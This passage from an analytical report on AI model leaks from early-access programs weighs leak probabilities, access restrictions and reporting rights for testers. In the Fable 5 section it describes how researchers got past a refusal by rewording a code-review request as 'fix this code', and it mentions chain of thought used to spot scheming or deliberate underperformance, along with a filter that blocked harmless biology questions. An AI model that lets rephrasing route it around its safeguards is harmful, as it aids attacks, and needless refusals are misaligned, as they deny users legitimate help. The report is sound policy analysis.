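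Shared accounts cause a different error if the developer counts accounts instead of people. If a developer issues 50 accounts and 20 people use each one, n is 1,000, and the risk of a leak at p = 0.1% is 63%. A developer that counted accounts would estimate the risk at 5%. The developer should also count a vendor's staff and anyone else who can access the model, such as the student in the trade-secrets case.

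People also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 49 members of a 50-person program each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the last has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 52%. Excluding that person would reduce it to about 5%, while excluding anyone else would barely change it.

In the formula, p is a person's chance of leaking over the whole program, so it is presumably higher for a program that lasts a year than for one that lasts a weekend. Some programs are now starting earlier. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators before a model was finished. The company had not named a partner or set terms of access, so it is too early to say how many people will take part.

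### Was a Mythos leak bound to happen?

David Lindner of Contrast Security made an informal version of this argument when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a Mythos leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each addition to "this elite group" made a leak more likely.

Lindner was right that adding people increases the risk, but whether a leak was inevitable depends on p. His estimate of "thousands" of people was plausible, since 50 organizations with 100 users each would make 5,000. With that many users, a leak would be almost certain at p = 0.1% but less likely than not at p = 0.01%. Partners could have lowered p by restricting which employees used the model and monitoring what they did.

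The April leak supports Lindner's argument less than it seems to, because it reportedly came through a vendor's contractor. The contractor could have accessed Mythos the same way even if Anthropic had invited no partners, although the group might then have had less reason to look for it. A better version of the argument would count everyone who could access the model, including vendors' staff.

No public report appears to trace a leak to one of the partner organizations, even though Anthropic expanded the program to about 200 of them in June. If a leak was nearly certain among the original partners' employees, the expansion should have made one even more likely. Perhaps the employees were more trustworthy than Lindner assumed, the partners' controls worked, or someone did leak and nobody found out.

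### Other models that may have leaked early

Contemporary reports say that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI, leaked in August 2022. The company had first released it to researchers, just over a thousand of them according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, people with access could get the weights from Hugging Face, and the model ran on a consumer graphics card.

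The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the Stable Diffusion leak to August 17 and describes people on 4chan using the model to make fake pornographic images of celebrities. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch article. ActuIA, a French publication about AI, also reported that the model leaked before its public release, but may have relied on the same article. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (Willison, 2022) dates the release to August 22, only about five days after the leak.

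None of these accounts identifies the leaker. The approved researchers are the obvious suspects, because they could download the files. Stability AI was also running a test with more than 10,000 people, but they apparently used the company's own servers, in which case they had no weights to leak. So n depends on the type of leak.

If this account is right, Stable Diffusion leaked from a program for researchers more than six months before LLaMA did. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, had thought LLaMA was probably the first proprietary AI model to be leaked before its owner released it. "Proprietary" doesn't quite describe Stable Diffusion, though, because its developer was about to give it away.

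It is harder to establish whether a later version, SDXL 0.9, leaked in the summer of 2023. Stability AI asked researchers to apply through Hugging Face with an academic email address, and planned to release the finished model openly in mid-July. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* also let an applicant accept the terms on behalf of an employer, which might then have given the files to people who had never applied. That would have made a leak easy, and people have claimed that one happened. But there seems to be no reliable contemporary report of when it happened or who was responsible, so it should not count as a confirmed case.

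The evidence is better for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models Meta released on July 23, 2024. That day, GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the model had allegedly leaked "accidentally" (the newsletter's quotation marks) the day before through a Hugging Face page, and that people could also download it through 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* said the page's owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. The first account gives the size as almost 820 gigabytes and the second as about 764, but these are probably the same size in different units, because computers sometimes count a gigabyte as about 7% larger.

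Longport, a news feed for investors, instead traced the leak to a GitHub page belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Longport also mentioned exposed test results, so there may have been two leaks, one of test scores from Microsoft's page and one of weights from Hugging Face. None of these sources is strong, and none identifies the owner of the Hugging Face page. The owner could have been a Meta employee, a partner with early access or someone else, so the leak may not have involved an early-access program.

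Stability AI and Meta both planned to publish these models within days or weeks. A recipient could easily have decided that sharing the files slightly early would hurt nobody, and an employee preparing a launch could have uploaded them too soon. Impatience and carelessness may therefore also be causes, though no leaker is known to have admitted to either.

### Why the record cannot give a leak rate

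Many programs have no publicly known leak. For example, outside groups tested GPT-5 before its launch, engineers at Shopify and Lovable tried Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta shared language models with researchers before LLaMA. These examples suggest that most testers keep to their agreements, but they are not enough to calculate a leak rate. That would require the number of programs, participants and leakers. Developers rarely publish how many programs they run or how many people take part, and nobody knows how many participants have leaked.

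If a program has no known leaks, that is some evidence that leaks are rare. If 5,000 people use a model and none leaks it, the average chance of a leak was, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06% per person. This assumes that the developer would have noticed any leak. If it would have noticed only half, the limit doubles to 0.12%. If it would have noticed almost none, the lack of known leaks is very weak evidence that leaks are rare.

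CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) that its statistics leave out malicious insiders who were never detected. Even for known cases, judging how risky a group is requires knowing its share of everyone with access. Weiland and colleagues cited a survey in which executives considered contractors and temporary staff the greatest internal risk, yet these workers accounted for only about 10% of the cases in CERT's database. They were twice as risky as the average insider if they made up 5% of everyone with access, but half as risky if they made up 20%.

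Most of the people behind the known leaks posted the model openly or talked about what they had done, which made those leaks more likely to become public. A tester who let a friend use a model for an evening, or quietly sold a file to one buyer, might leave no public trace. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent leaks motivated by openness or protest and underrepresent those motivated by money or espionage.

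### Which leaks could better vetting have prevented?

The Mythos leak is the best candidate for a leak that vetting might have prevented. The contractor belonged to a group that looked for unreleased models, which a developer would want to know before giving the contractor access to one. Weiland and colleagues found a few cases of business partners hiring people with criminal backgrounds or links to the "Internet underground", and they advised companies to require partners to vet their staff as carefully as the companies vetted their own. But the contractor's group met in a private channel, so an ordinary background check might have missed the connection. Curiosity about new models is also common among people who are good at testing them. Limiting which models the contractor's account could open would have been more dependable than vetting.

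Vetting would have done less to prevent the other leaks. Mistral would have needed its customer to screen employees, and enthusiasm about AI would hardly have disqualified anyone. Letting fewer of those employees copy the files would have been more useful. Meta and Stability AI could have approved fewer researchers. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, cutting a program from 1,000 people to 100 would reduce the risk of a leak from 63% to about 10%, even if the developer chose the 100 at random. If the owner of the Llama 3.1 page published it too soon by mistake, a loyalty check would not have helped.

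If a red-teamer sold access to Oceanus to a proxy reseller, questions about money troubles or business ties might have revealed a risk. Those questions would not have helped if the reseller had stolen the red-teamer's key.

Much of the Sora protesters' grievance came from how OpenAI ran the program, so vetting them at the start could not have revealed it. Choosing artists who were less likely to criticize the company would have strengthened the charge that it wanted them for publicity. OpenAI would have had a better chance of preventing the protest by regularly asking testers whether they were satisfied and letting unhappy ones leave on good terms.

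## Does tighter access protect models or weaken outside testing?

Tighter access can both protect models and weaken outside testing. Keeping weights on the developer's servers would have prevented the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, and limiting each account to its assigned models would probably have prevented the Mythos leak. Account limits have little effect on testing. Keeping weights on the developer's servers restricts it more, because some research needs a copy of the weights. Admitting fewer testers and controlling what they publish protect models less reliably, and make it more likely that outsiders will miss a danger or keep quiet about one.

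### What each restriction would have stopped

The table applies eight options to the main leaks, treating the reported sale of Oceanus as real.

| Option | Leaks it would probably have prevented | Leaks it would not have prevented | Main cost to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access instead of weights | LLaMA, Miqu | Sora, Mythos, Oceanus | Testers cannot freely inspect or retrain the model |
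| Fewer testers | None for certain | Any of them could still have happened | Less varied expertise |
| Personal accounts that open only assigned models | Mythos | LLaMA, Miqu, Sora, Oceanus | Very little |
| Shorter access | Possibly Sora | LLaMA, Miqu, Oceanus | Rushed tests |
| Testing on the developer's premises | All five | Information leaks | Distant testers drop out, and the developer can watch the rest |
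| A weaker copy | None, though a leak does less damage | Miqu, which was already quantized | Results may not apply to the real model |
| A marked copy | None, unless the mark deters someone | Miqu, which was already watermarked | Very little |
| Open release | LLaMA, Miqu | Sora, Mythos and Oceanus, unless the developer gave up control of them too | None, but a danger found later is too late to contain |

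Personal credentials would not have stopped the LLaMA or Sora leaks. Meta's download links for LLaMA were already personal, and the protesters who leaked Sora expected to lose their access.

Shorter access periods would have cut the Mythos leak from two weeks to a few days. They would not have prevented the Oceanus leak, because someone reportedly resold the model within hours and no useful test is that short. They might have helped with Sora, because the artists' program ran for about nine months, long enough for a grievance to develop.

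Testing on the developer's premises offers the strongest protection in theory. A tester using a locked-down computer in the developer's office could not easily upload weights, connect the model to a public app or sell a login. But Mistral's customer wanted the model for its own systems, and OpenAI could not realistically have brought hundreds of artists to San Francisco. On-site testing suits a few specialists doing the most sensitive tests.

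Releasing a model openly, as Meta did with Llama 2, prevents a leak only by removing the limits on access. For a model like Mythos, open release would have given everyone the abilities that Anthropic wanted defenders to have first.

### The case for tighter access

People who favor tighter access mainly point to what the newest models can do. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon Web Services, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that companies, governments and universities need a chance to protect their systems before adversaries gain these abilities. On this view, even a few months of control justify some inconvenience to testers.

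Testers' access can also be more dangerous than a customer's, because developers often switch off safeguards for them. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests run by two outside groups. The UK's AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that block hacking requests, to measure what the model could do under realistic conditions. Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to keep its tests isolated. Nobody leaked a model in either case, but both show that developers depend on the precautions outside testers take.

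American security officials worried about the number of recipients. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would join Project Glasswing, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

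### What outside testing loses

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out that outside evaluators can help confirm that a developer's own tests measure the right things. How well they can do this depends on what they get to see. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has said that such notes let assessors identify cases of scheming or deliberate underperformance that might not otherwise be visible.

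Logging can also weaken outside testing. A developer that stores every request can see an evaluator's test questions and could train the next model to do well on them. Zero data retention avoids this, but it also removes the records that would reveal a leak.

Developers can reduce the exposure by letting outsiders review a test without running it. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do with them. Over several weeks, it then shared its methods and results with outside assessors, who did not need to repeat the retraining. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their recommendations, and recorded which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected others. But reviewers who cannot try the model themselves are less likely to find a danger the company didn't think to test for.

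The independence of outside testing is harder to protect than its depth. METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers cannot know what METR would have published without that requirement, though the disclosure does not show that OpenAI changed anything. OpenAI says it reviews such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The confidentiality check protects the model, but the accuracy check also gives OpenAI the final say when it and an evaluator disagree about what is accurate.

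Evaluators who want to test the next model need the developer to invite them back, so they may avoid harsh conclusions even if nobody asks them to. There is no public evidence that METR or any other evaluator has softened a finding for this reason, though it would be hard to detect. A smaller program makes the problem worse because each place is more valuable and fewer outsiders could contradict a softened report.

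### Leaking a model and disclosing a danger

Leaking a model lets other people use it, whereas disclosing a danger tells them what the model can do or how its safeguards fail. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model will explain how to shut down a water plant. The tester can warn the developer and a government agency without sharing a login. Posting the login would add nothing to the warning and would let strangers ask the model the same question.

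Confidentiality agreements can treat both disclosing problems with an access program and leaking access to a model as breaches, which is a mistake if the aim is safety. The Sora protesters did both when they publicly complained about OpenAI's approval rule and leaked access to the model through an app.

The distinction is less clear for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. If the model is public, anyone who learns a jailbreak can use it immediately, so publishing the exact wording can be as harmful as leaking access. In June 2026, a jailbreak report led to the shutdown of two of Anthropic's models.

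### How Amazon's finding reached the White House

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then looked for ways around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security problems. Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

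Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Two sources familiar with Amazon told them that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound more deliberate, reporting that Amazon called officials that Thursday night to share its report and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Both accounts could be true, since a chance remark could have led to a formal report hours later. Amazon's sources had a reason to prefer the version in which the company had not set out to hurt a business partner.

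On June 12, the government demanded that Anthropic take the models down within 90 minutes, then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off access for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

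The Amazon researchers did not need privileged access to test Fable, which was on sale to the public and which Amazon had announced was generally available on its cloud. But Moussouris wrote that they also tested Mythos, which was restricted. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so it probably had permission, and that part of the work did depend on privileged access. Amazon also had a political advantage because it hosted Anthropic's models, had invested at least $13 billion in the company, and had a chief executive who was already talking to the White House. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have had to email and wait for a reply.

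Nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon leaked a model. Its researchers shared a finding, and in its public statements Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was but does not accuse Amazon of breaking any agreement. Amazon initially would not confirm that it had done the tests and said only that governments often seek its advice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Herzog later wrote that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections.

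The finding was probably minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Moussouris considered the prompts ordinary defensive work that a useful model has to support. Her opinion carries weight because she has designed programs for reporting security flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. The Amazon paper does not appear to be public, so other experts cannot check her reading. A source on the government's side told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

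Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reported user complaints about restricted coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions.

The episode is a good argument for letting testers warn the government and for sending their warnings to people who can assess them. The Commerce Department's model-testing center, CAISI, could have compared Fable with its rivals. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

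### What should a tester be free to report?

A confidentiality agreement should let a tester report a serious danger without the developer's permission, at least to people who can act on it. The developer should normally hear first, because it can change a hosted model for every user. If it doesn't respond or disputes the finding, the tester should be able to go to a government body with technical staff, such as CAISI or AISI. If the tester used the model to find a flaw in someone else's software, the maker of that software also needs to know. Public disclosure can usually wait until there is a fix, and even then it doesn't need to include a working attack.

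None of this requires the tester to share a credential. A government evaluator that wants to reproduce the result can ask the developer for its own account.

The contract excerpts OpenAI has published do not clearly allow testers to report safety concerns to a government agency. They let testers disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure, but a voluntary warning would not qualify. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, which is too late for a warning about a model that is about to launch. The terms are also confidential, so a tester unsure what they allowed could not freely show them to an outsider. OpenAI published only excerpts, so the full contracts may contain an exception for safety reports.

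The excerpts also cover the outputs of unreleased versions. Results from a version without safeguards, like the one METR tested, may be the best evidence of what the model can do, but they could stay confidential long after the ordinary version goes on sale.

Testers who were never invited need a different kind of protection. In software security, a company can offer them a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who look for flaws in good faith and follow stated rules. Such promises do not bind governments, and badly written laws can unintentionally restrict defensive work. Moussouris cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added language on "intrusion software" so broad that it covered the reporting of security flaws, and exemptions for defensive work took years to negotiate.

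After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks. The announcement did not mention legal protection for those researchers. Anthropic also proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale could help testers decide how urgently to report a finding and how much detail to publish. It would be more credible if people who do not sell or host AI models also helped write it.

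### How access changed during 2026

The largest programs expanded after the April leak. In June, Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to about 200. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that each member had to meet security requirements, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company would not name the new members. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic began offering the abilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders through security companies' products.

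OpenAI's plans for evaluators became vaguer over time. On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company announced that outside groups could assess models during training, and said it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work. Constantin pointed out that the announcement set no access terms. OpenAI was in talks with METR and with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Testing during training could reveal a danger while there is still time to change the model, but it would also let outsiders learn about a product months before its launch. The missing terms therefore matter for secrecy as well as independence.

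Anthropic published far more in October, when it merged Glasswing with an older program for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. The middle tier is for organizations that test systems through authorized attacks, and allows up to 75 users. The top tier allows up to 25 and covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into it, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

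Several of the rules address weaknesses that earlier leaks exposed. In the upper two tiers, organizations must turn off API keys, use phishing-resistant logins, run background checks, and add only people on the team named in the application. The lowest tier stops accepting API keys on December 15. Because keys can be copied, removing them makes it harder to build something like the Sora protesters' app or to supply a reseller. Members also need separate approval to use the models to serve customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

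The rules still leave gaps. For many of the security requirements, Anthropic relies on organizations' own statements that they comply. The caps apply to each organization, so 200 organizations with 25 users each would still give 5,000 people access. The program is for customers, and Anthropic has not published equivalent rules for vendors, the reported source of the April leak.

Giving security professionals more access does not necessarily increase independent testing of AI. Members of the program use Claude to examine software, and their employers have little reason to publish criticism of Claude itself. Approval relaxes only the safeguards on hacking, so it does not help a biologist who wants to test whether a model would assist with a dangerous virus. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it cut off a leaker,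 but an evaluator would have to trust Anthropic not to use the same power against a critic. The public guide only summarizes the contract, which applicants can read in full in the application portal.

### Pay, credit and freedom to criticize

If grievances cause some leaks, treating testers better might prevent those leaks. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside safety assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Paying the Sora artists, who were unpaid, would have answered their first complaint but not their objection to the approval rule. Payment would probably have made no difference to the Mythos group, which reportedly acted out of curiosity.

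Pay could also discourage resale, because a paid tester has more to lose. But it can make evaluators less independent. Anthropic said in September that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years in an arrangement that includes embedding evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but said neither existed yet. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it accepts access and free use of models from developers, so it still depends on their cooperation.

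Developers can easily give testers public credit, which might satisfy those who want recognition. Freedom to criticize probably matters more, at least for leaks like Sora's, since people who can publish a complaint have less need to stage a protest. To protect the model, a developer could keep the right to remove confidential details within a fixed number of days but give up the right to approve conclusions.

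There is almost no evidence on whether paying testers or changing publication rules affects leaks. No developer appears to have published a comparison of leaks across programs that differ in either respect. Comparing paid and unpaid programs could also mislead, because paid assessors tend to be organizations with reputations to protect, while the Sora testers were mostly individuals.

Testing whether paying testers reduces leaks would be difficult because leaks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of unpaid testers leak, and pay cuts that to 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 47,000 testers in each group, far more than any of these programs is known to have had. Developers could learn more easily from smaller problems, such as shared passwords, complaints and testers who quit, if they recorded them and published the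 totals. The case for paying testers and letting them criticize therefore rests mostly on fairness and better testing, with protection against leaks as a plausible added benefit.
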